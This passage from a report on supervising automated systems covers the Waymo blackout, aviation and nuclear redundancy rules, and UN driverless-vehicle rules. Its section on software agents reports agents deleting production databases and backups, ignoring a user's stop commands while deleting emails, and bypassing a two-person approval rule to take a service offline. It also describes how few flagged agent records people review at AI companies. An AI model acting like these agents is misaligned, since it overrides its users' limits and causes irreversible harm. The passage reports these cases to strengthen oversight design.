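Supervisors need both to learn of a danger in time and to have a way to stop the system. The goals of oversight also vary in difficulty. The easiest is for a person to take over when the machine reaches its limits. Finding the machine's errors while it is running is harder. The hardest goal is for the person and the machine together to outperform either one alone, because the supervisor must then also avoid overruling the machine when it is right.

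Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may also need limits built in before deployment. They distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight does not require people to react quickly, but it cannot stop an accident in progress.

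There is little evidence for the framework so far. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other, much like the shirking guards in Sagan's argument. The framework can therefore show weaknesses in a plan, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

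### The San Francisco blackout

Even a supervisor who meets all five conditions can attend to only so many problems at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, some of them in the middle. One resident told Fortune that five of the taxis were crowding the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

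*Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days after the blackout, explains what went wrong. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. It said it would now tell its cars about regional power cuts, so that they could cross more decisively, and would revise its emergency plans.

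Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many taxis at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. She and Koopman both think operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. California's vehicle regulator said it was already drafting standards for how responsive remote drivers must be.

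In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about other possible causes. The blackout might have cut the wireless links, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. He also suspected that companies handle their queues badly, making delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some taxis were blocking others, and an assistant who answers requests one by one may release a car that has nowhere to go. Waymo's account supports the view that requests exceeded capacity, but it gives no figures for requests or staff, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from understaffing and how much from poor use of staff.

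### Why one event overwhelms a sufficient staff

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car asks for help about once every 30 minutes, which makes 0.44 requests a second across the fleet. Fifteen human assistants, each taking 20 seconds per request, can together handle 0.75 a second. On an ordinary day they are busy 59 per cent of the time and, if requests arrive at random, only about one request in 23 has to wait.

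During a blackout, each car sends a request every 10 minutes instead. Requests rise to 1.33 a second, and the backlog grows by 1.33 − 0.75 = 0.58 a second, or about 35 a minute.

The backlog of requests cannot keep growing at that rate, because after 23 minutes it would exceed the number of cars. A car waiting for an answer sends no new request, so requests arrive more slowly as more cars stop.

| Minutes into the blackout | Backlog at a steady 35 a minute | Backlog if waiting cars send nothing new |
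|---|---|---|
| 5 | 175 | 138 |
| 10 | 350 | 221 |
| 20 | 700 | 303 |
| 30 | 1,050 | 333 |

The backlog levels off at 350 requests, when the 450 cars still moving send 0.75 requests a second, as many as the assistants can clear. At that point 44 per cent of the fleet is stationary, and a car waits nearly eight minutes for an answer that normally takes 20 seconds. The result is worse if the stationary cars block others, which then also need help. Once the power is back, the assistants need about another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

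The fleet's manager could have studied a year of ordinary days without foreseeing this. The cars normally send about 27 requests a minute. If they send them independently, the standard deviation is about 5, and the assistants' capacity of 45 a minute leaves a comfortable margin. A minute with 80 requests would be ten standard deviations above the average, which should practically never happen. But a blackout makes every car more likely to send a request, so the requests are no longer independent. Assuming that they are is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of two pumps that share a power cable.

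The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. With ten times as many cars, the average number of requests grows tenfold, but the random variation in that number grows only about threefold. The company could therefore keep the same margin against ordinary variation with about 108 assistants instead of 150. It would look more efficient, but in a blackout its backlog would initially grow by about 475 requests a minute instead of 350.

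To keep up with the blackout using staff alone, the original fleet would need at least 27 assistants, who would be busy only a third of the time on ordinary days. Two alternatives would require no extra staff. If the cars had information about the blackout and requested help half as often, requests would fall to 0.67 a second, which the existing fifteen assistants could handle. This is essentially the change that Waymo announced. The company could also limit the number of moving cars to 450, which is Koopman's remedy of suspending service early, but this works only if the other 350 cars can park without requesting help.

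### When agents act faster than people

Software agents can leave a supervisor even less time than a car does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 reported incidents in which an AI agent failed the people who used or encountered it, and sorted the failures into 12 types. In 453 of the incidents, a person had been involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent had been working largely by itself.

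All 12 failure types occurred in both groups. The type called "no timely intervention", in which people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it, appeared in 60 incidents, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely by itself. The counts come from two public incident databases, so they reflect what journalists and users chose to report and cannot show how common each failure is. The time available to intervene can be very short. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds.

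A stop command can fail even when the supervisor notices the problem in time. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent begin to delete her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program directly, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that people who regained control usually did so from outside the conversation with the agent. A prohibition typed into that conversation is one more instruction for the agent to process, and it does not physically prevent the agent from taking the prohibited action. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a production database during an explicit freeze on all changes.

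Requiring a person's approval before important actions fails if the agent can skip the approval, if nobody has required it for the action that matters, or if the person approves everything. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but its coding agent Kiro was working with an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. Kiro deleted and recreated a working environment, which took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

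In 2025, many companies still gave their agents little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of these systems, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. In interviews, builders said they had deliberately given up some capability to keep control. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts, and respondents could skip questions. The survey also covers only agents from before November 2025, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the research on oversight predates agents that work through long tasks alone.

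People at the companies that develop the most advanced AI now see very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects figures that the companies published voluntarily. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read about one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding work were sent for review.

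These proportions do not by themselves show that the oversight is inadequate, because that depends on whether the 50 records that people do read include the dangerous ones. If each flagged record took 15 minutes to read, 100,000 a week would occupy 625 full-time reviewers. Most of them would probably be looking at false alarms, which would affect their attention in the way Bainbridge described.

### Choosing what people should check

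A system's ability to identify its own doubtful outputs can matter as much as its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems that audited 750 medical cases. Each system read a patient's records, answered a question such as whether the patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence. A hospital could accept answers above a set confidence level and send the rest to a clinician.

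Suppose the system handles a share *c* of the cases alone and gets a fraction *a* of those right, while clinicians get a fraction *h* of the others right. The overall reliability is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90 per cent of the time. They chose each system's confidence threshold using half of the cases, then used the other half to check whether the system and clinicians together reached 76 per cent accuracy, with a margin for statistical error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review.

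| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Lowest clinician accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted whether it was right than GPT-5.4's did. Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were therefore more accurate, and its arrangement depended less on the clinicians. The percentages in that row follow from the formula. If tired or overtrusting clinicians were right only 75 per cent of the time, only the Sonnet 5 arrangement would still meet the target.

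The exact percentages deserve some caution. Nobody measured the 90 per cent figure for clinicians, and the cases they receive would be harder than average. Some systems give only a few distinct confidence levels, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. One system needed review for 61.9 per cent of its cases and another for 33.9 per cent, although they were equally accurate and the first one's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right. A target of 76 per cent is undemanding for medicine. To reach 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to a clinician, which leaves very little automated.

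Disagreement between two agents can also guide reviewers. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical trial reports into a table. Its review queue, based largely on such disagreements, contained 15.6 per cent of the table's cells but about 40 per cent of the errors. Checking those cells raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 per cent, whereas checking the same number at random raised it only to 93.0 per cent. The random figure matches what a reviewer would achieve by correcting every error she saw, so both results are probably best cases. The queue also misses errors on which the agents agree. AI models' mistakes are correlated, which suggests that there will be many such errors.

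### Designs that make supervision workable

Supervision is most reliable when the system can wait safely for an answer. The delivery robot should request instructions before it reaches the railway and stay on the pavement until somebody replies. A slow answer then delays the delivery by only a few minutes, and the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. Smith similarly argues that a driverless taxi should not count as able to manage on its own if it merely stops in a live traffic lane until help arrives.

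The equivalent for a software agent is to require human approval before any irreversible step, and to enforce that requirement outside the agent. For example, a bank can refuse a large payment until a second person approves it from their own account, which the agent cannot access. The stop control also needs its own connection to the machinery, and staff should test it while the agent is busy.

A company has to staff for the worst event affecting many cars at once that it considers plausible, and it needs a rule that automatically reduces the load. In the hypothetical fleet, cars could start parking themselves once the backlog passed 45 requests, which is one minute's work for the assistants. That rule would take effect in under two minutes, probably long before a manager understood what was happening.

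Managers can measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, which also gives them practice. If they catch 45 of 50, the true rate is probably at least about 80 per cent, but that does not quite establish the 80.5 per cent that the GPT-5.4 arrangement needs. People should also check a random sample of the outputs that no monitor flagged, because a triage system's records do not show the errors it missed. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among unflagged outputs is probably below 1 per cent.

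Some failures will still happen too fast for any supervisor to stop. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read, understand and halt it. Protection had to be in place beforehand, through a narrower access token and a backup the agent could not reach, both of which people can check without hurrying.

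## How do aviation and nuclear regulators mandate redundancy?

Aviation regulators limit how likely a dangerous failure may be, but seldom explicitly require a second sensor or pump. For the worst failures, however, manufacturers cannot satisfy the rules with a single part. Regulators also let manufacturers rely on airline pilots, who are among the best-trained supervisors of automation, to deal with some failures. The more a manufacturer relies on pilots, the fewer backups it may have to install. Nuclear regulators specify more of the design themselves.

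### The American rule for airliners

Section 25.1309 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations applies to nearly all the equipment on large passenger aircraft. Its present wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule covers *failure conditions*, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all braking, regardless of which faults caused them. A manufacturer rates each failure condition by severity, and the rating determines how rare it must be. The companion guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numerical probabilities for the severity categories.

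| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

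In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. The guidance treats any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The general rule before 2024, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, did not include this single-failure requirement. The requirement was in FAA guidance and in the rules for particular systems, such as flight controls.

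The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed all system failures together to cause one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

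### From a hazard to a design

The assessment starts with what the aircraft does and only later reaches the parts:

1. Engineers list every function and consider what would happen if it stopped, or if it acted when it should not. The FAA calls this a functional hazard assessment.
2. They rate the severity of each result.
3. They choose a design that can meet the limit for that rating. For a catastrophic condition, this usually means at least two independent ways of preventing it.
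4. They analyse the design. A simple review is often enough for a major condition. Hazardous and catastrophic ones normally need detailed study, which may trace each part's failure forward to its effects and each possible accident back to its causes.
5. They look for common-cause failures, which could come from leaking fluid, a local fire, a sensor that supplies several systems or an error in the requirements.
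6. They check every action that the analysis expects from pilots or mechanics.

Redundancy is one of eleven techniques in the guidance, alongside separating systems, warning the crew and limiting the damage a failure can do. According to the guidance, one technique alone is seldom adequate. In one part of the 2024 rule, the FAA wrote "fault tolerance" where the European version uses "redundancy", because manufacturers might read "redundancy" as an order to build a particular design.

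In this process, a sensor has a failure rate, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. The manufacturer must instead verify that the aircraft will alert the pilots, that they will recognise the alert and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If specialists judge the alert recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may assume that the pilots will respond successfully, which effectively gives them a failure rate of zero.

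### Failures that nobody has noticed

Until 2024, US rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a disaster. A rule introduced that year requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they can stay hidden.

Stricter limits apply where two failures together can cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding fault tolerance is impractical. The hidden failures must then have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If one hidden failure is already present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must also be "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

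The probability that a hidden failure is present is roughly the part's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. A valve that fails once in 100,000 hours needs a check at least every 100 hours to keep that probability within 1 in 1,000. Where safety depends on such checks, they become mandatory maintenance.

The four hypothetical designs below all have an average risk of one in a billion per flight hour, but only two satisfy the new limits.

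| Chance that a hidden failure is present | Chance per hour that the remaining part then fails | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | No, hidden failures are too common |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No, an aircraft with the hidden failure is too dangerous |

In the last design, a few aircraft would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in every hour of flight, and the fleet average would not show this.

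The FAA had proposed the 1 in 1,000 limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would burden manufacturers even where a disaster required four or five separate failures. The FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier 737 and gave it larger engines. The engines and their casings could push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

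The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side, so the second sensor gave MCAS no redundancy. If the active sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down for about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

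Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised procedures if necessary. It expected them to respond within three seconds. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

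Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings.

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but after flight tests Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, out of 4.2 available in the nose-down direction. Two uncorrected activations could then push the stabiliser to its limit. Boeing reassessed the change and kept the hazard rating, but it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so some FAA specialists may not have known about the change. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

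On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it without noticing. On the next flight, the control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS activated 12 times in three minutes and 40 seconds before the crew turned off the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew then landed the plane safely.

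The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, much as Boeing had expected, but he did not use the switches that reverse the stabiliser until MCAS had been moving it for ten seconds. The crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. The usual sign of a runaway is continuous movement, whereas MCAS kept stopping and starting. After more than 20 further activations in about six minutes, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

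The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency order telling pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure, an interim measure that again relied on the crew. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Flight data suggest that they later switched the stabiliser's electric motor back on. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

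### How the rating removed the backup

In the 17 years before the first crash, 737s had 25 stall warnings of this kind during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. The fleet flew more than 240 million hours in that time, so the rate was about one warning per 10 million flight hours. At roughly that failure rate, whether one sensor is enough depends on the severity rating.

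| If the failure is rated | Limit per flight hour | Is one sensor enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, with a margin of about 100 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Borderline, and only after detailed analysis |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | No, because a single failure must not cause it |

Rating the failure as major rather than catastrophic made the limit on its probability 10,000 times looser and removed the ban on single failures. Boeing could have compared both sensors, but the rating did not require it. The reasoning was circular in practice, because Boeing used the pilots' expected response to justify the rating and then used the rating to justify a single sensor, which left the pilots as the only backup.

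On all three flights, the pilots responded differently from how Boeing had assumed. The first Lion Air crew still saved the aircraft, so expecting pilots to succeed was not absurd, but everyone on the other two flights died. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to reject the assumption that pilots would reliably succeed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

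### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA (2020) allowed the 737 MAX to return to service after Boeing had changed the system in several ways:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act on one faulty reading.
- It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- Its movements stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
- A separate monitor compares the two computers' stabiliser commands and shuts down erroneous ones.
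- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft. Previously it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

As with the railway signals around Gothenburg, the system does not have to identify which sensor is wrong. The pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the software can stop acting.

Most importantly, the FAA changed its standard so that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The review also found a rare computer fault, unrelated to the sensors, that would have required the pilots to act quickly, and the new monitor deals with it.

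Congress changed aircraft certification in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA had long delegated much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. According to Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act tightened supervision of this delegation, banned undue pressure on those employees and required manufacturers to run safety management systems. It also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* adds that manufacturers must consider how pilots would realistically respond to alerts when they assess the flight controls of new and derivative designs.

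The FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises documenting pilots' response times and considering what happens if they act late or not at all. It also warns against using crew action in place of proper system design. However, the final decision still depends largely on specialists' judgement of whether the crew will cope, supported by simulator tests in complicated cases. The law and guidance have made a mistake like Boeing's less likely, but a manufacturer can still treat the pilot as a fully reliable component.

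### Nuclear plants and shared software failures

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements leave their safe range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires that no single failure prevent this shutdown. A typical system has four channels, each with its own sensors and power supply, and triggers a shutdown when two of them detect a problem. Plants must keep the channels physically separate and electrically independent, so that a fire or short circuit in one does not disable the others. Plants must also protect the protection system from faults in the equipment used for normal operation.

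Separation offers little protection if all four channels run the same software, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy for digital systems with four main points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough diversity and enough layers of defence.
2. It examines each accident in the plant's safety analysis on the assumption that a shared digital failure happens at the same time.
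3. If that failure would disable a safety function, the applicant provides a diverse means of performing the same function, or a different function that gives adequate protection.
4. The control room has displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the digital system and different from it.

This analysis assumes that the software has failed, however unlikely that is, whereas the aviation rule depends on the likelihood of failure. The diverse means can be a simpler system of a lower safety grade if its quality is adequate. Manual action can also qualify if operators have enough time.

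Nuclear companies have long complained about the cost of a second system, which needs its own design, testing and maintenance, and can shut down a healthy plant by mistake. They also argue that the requirement discourages operators from replacing ageing analogue equipment. Like Perrow, they object to the added complexity. The case for diversity is that testing cannot rule out a shared error in complex software.

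The NRC expanded the policy in May 2023. Applicants can still follow the older approach, but they can now use a risk analysis to show how much a shared failure matters. If the risk is low enough, they can propose measures other than diversity. They can also propose an alternative to the independent control-room equipment if the plant is comparably safe without it.

This approach can show that a backup may not be worth its cost, but the result depends on how often the software is assumed to fail. Suppose a certain accident occurs once in 1,000 years and the software fails to respond to one in 1,000 such accidents. The two would coincide once in a million years. A diverse backup that works 99 times in 100 would reduce this to once in 100 million years, which may not justify its cost if the consequences are mild. But if the software fails in one in ten accidents, a plant without the backup would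 face the combination once in 10,000 years. Engineers have no generally accepted way to measure the software's failure probability, so the analysis is most convincing when the plant remains acceptably safe even if the software always fails.

### Machine learning in aircraft

For complex software, aviation regulators rely on *development assurance* rather than expecting manufacturers to test every possible state. This means controlling how engineers specify, write and check the software, with more rigour for more severe hazards. Under DO-178C, the main software standard, engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code's structure their tests exercise.

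Neither method, as it stands, suits a neural network. The code of a network that recognises runways in camera images consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, so a single image may exercise nearly all of it. What the network recognises depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can link any one of them to a requirement such as "detect a runway in heavy rain". The code could therefore pass every structural test even if the network missed runways in heavy rain.

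In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance that supplements these methods with *learning assurance*. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, control the training and test the model on data not used in training. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet those with greater autonomy. In November 2025, EASA proposed similar formal specifications.

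The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Models that keep learning are harder to certify because the system in flight may differ from the one engineers tested.

The European and American guidance leaves the severity limits in place. A network that misses one runway in 1,000 could therefore support a critical function only if an independent component caught its errors, such as the verified backup controller in a Simplex design.

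### Conditions for these mandates to work

Redundancy requirements work only if engineers rate the severity of a failure before counting on safeguards to limit it. For MCAS, they would first have had to work out what repeated activation could do if nobody corrected it. The regulator also has to learn of design changes that affect the severity rating. An increase in the stabiliser's movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees could easily look routine to anyone who did not know that the rating depended on it.

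Operating experience also has to reach the people who do the analysis. The 737 MAX fleet had flown only about 500,000 hours before the first crash, far too few to test the claims in its safety assessment. But angle-of-attack sensors had already failed on older 737s, and Boeing could have learned from those failures which warnings accompany them.

Finally, the regulator needs enough time and expertise to challenge the manufacturer. The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours reviewing the 737 MAX, or over 30 years' work for one person. A review of that size is practical for an aircraft that will fly for decades, but hardly for every update to software that changes each month.

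## What do the rules for driverless vehicles require?

Like the aviation rules, the newest rules for driverless vehicles call for few specific parts. They mostly require manufacturers to show that they manage safety well, and to keep showing it once the cars are on the road.

The main example is a pair of texts that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international rules for fully driverless systems. They apply to an *automated driving system*, which does all the steering, braking and signalling while it is switched on. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules do not cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

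### Two UN texts with different legal force

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty. Under that treaty, a government authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content but belongs to a 1998 treaty, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

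Neither text binds a manufacturer by itself yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. It is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force the same day, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound when it enters into force.

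The global regulation is looser still. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start putting all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so only has to explain why in writing.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The framework has four main requirements besides fallback:

- *A safety management system*, which auditors check.
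- *A safety case* showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
- *Testing* in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes that no single method is sufficient, and manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible.
- *Monitoring and reporting* once the vehicles are in use, with a data recorder in each one.

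Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. His remarks appear in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

In comments to NHTSA on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, objected that the comparison with a human driver did not define the human baseline or explain how to show that a system matched it. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, also thought the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

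The Alliance proposed replacing the human benchmark, for now, with the absence of unreasonable risk. It also opposed government review of safety cases before deployment in the United States, arguing that no country has the technical capacity to assess them as deeply as the draft envisaged. Consumer Reports wanted independent experts or the regulator to check each case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. The Alliance is right that the human benchmark is hard to measure, but "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure.

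The draft also included an absolute rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance replied that every driving system is subject to blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and physical limits on how quickly a vehicle can stop. SAE, the engineers' association, suggested guidance to make the rule more practical. Under this guidance, if the system helped cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and show that it had dealt with the problem before the system could be approved.

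### Falling back when the system cannot continue

The rules distinguish driving features that need a *fallback user*, a person in the vehicle who must take over when asked, from those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a car with a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

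The Alliance's comments quote the draft as requiring the car to assess continuously whether the user is "awake" and "correctly seated", terms the draft did not define. A person can be awake and upright while reading, so the text also includes a test of whether the user is "suitably engaged" at the handover, based partly on where they are looking.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed strengthening this handover procedure. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises their proposals, which date from autumn 2026 and are not yet rules. The car would keep safe control until the handover was complete, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the person took over. If the person was still not suitably engaged when time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition.

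The framework specifies when a vehicle must reach that condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance's examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. These options differ greatly in danger, and the company's engineers choose between them. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed clarifying that a vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for must at least aim to stop in a safe place, whether or not it has a fallback user.

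A manufacturer must report an "ADS failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary". SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or one that conflicts with other traffic on the way. The manufacturer would therefore not have to report, under this heading, a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend. If a lorry then hit the car, the manufacturer might have to report the collision, but the regulator would have missed the earlier warning.

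The draft was firmer about collisions, after which it required the vehicle to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. This rule would have prohibited the second movement in the Cruise accident. The Alliance objected that in many parts of the United States an officer may take a long time to arrive.

### Restarting, and help from a distance

Regulators have worked out stopping better than any other part of fallback. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, found that both regulations and technical standards contain little about what happens after the car stops. They list nearly 30 reasons for a fallback, including a long interruption of the radio link, a failure of the car's own power supply and sudden ice. How the car should restart depends on the reason. A car that stopped in a patch of fog can leave when the fog lifts, while a car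 that has lost one of its two power supplies might be able to drive slowly to a garage but should not continue its journey.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. After a stop, a vehicle may move off only once its own checks, or a person on board or at a distance, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. German rules allow a stranded car to request an alternative manoeuvre from its remote supervisor, while Swiss rules allow only a driver on the spot to move a car if the system cannot get it away by itself.

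Kröger and Brettin doubt that handing the problem to a remote operator solves it. They expect mistakes for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave, but still consider outside assistance indispensable while the technology is being introduced.

The UN rules leave the role of remote staff largely open. According to a proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the text contains 19 references to "remote" but defines only *remote termination*, which disables a driving feature until somebody lifts the order. In October, Britain suggested separating remote termination from fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It also raised the possibility of a new requirement for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive. In another paper, Britain listed questions the drafters had yet to settle about the mitigated risk condition, including its definition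 and the duties that follow a stop.

### The earlier rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads while the driver attends to something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The handover works roughly as follows:

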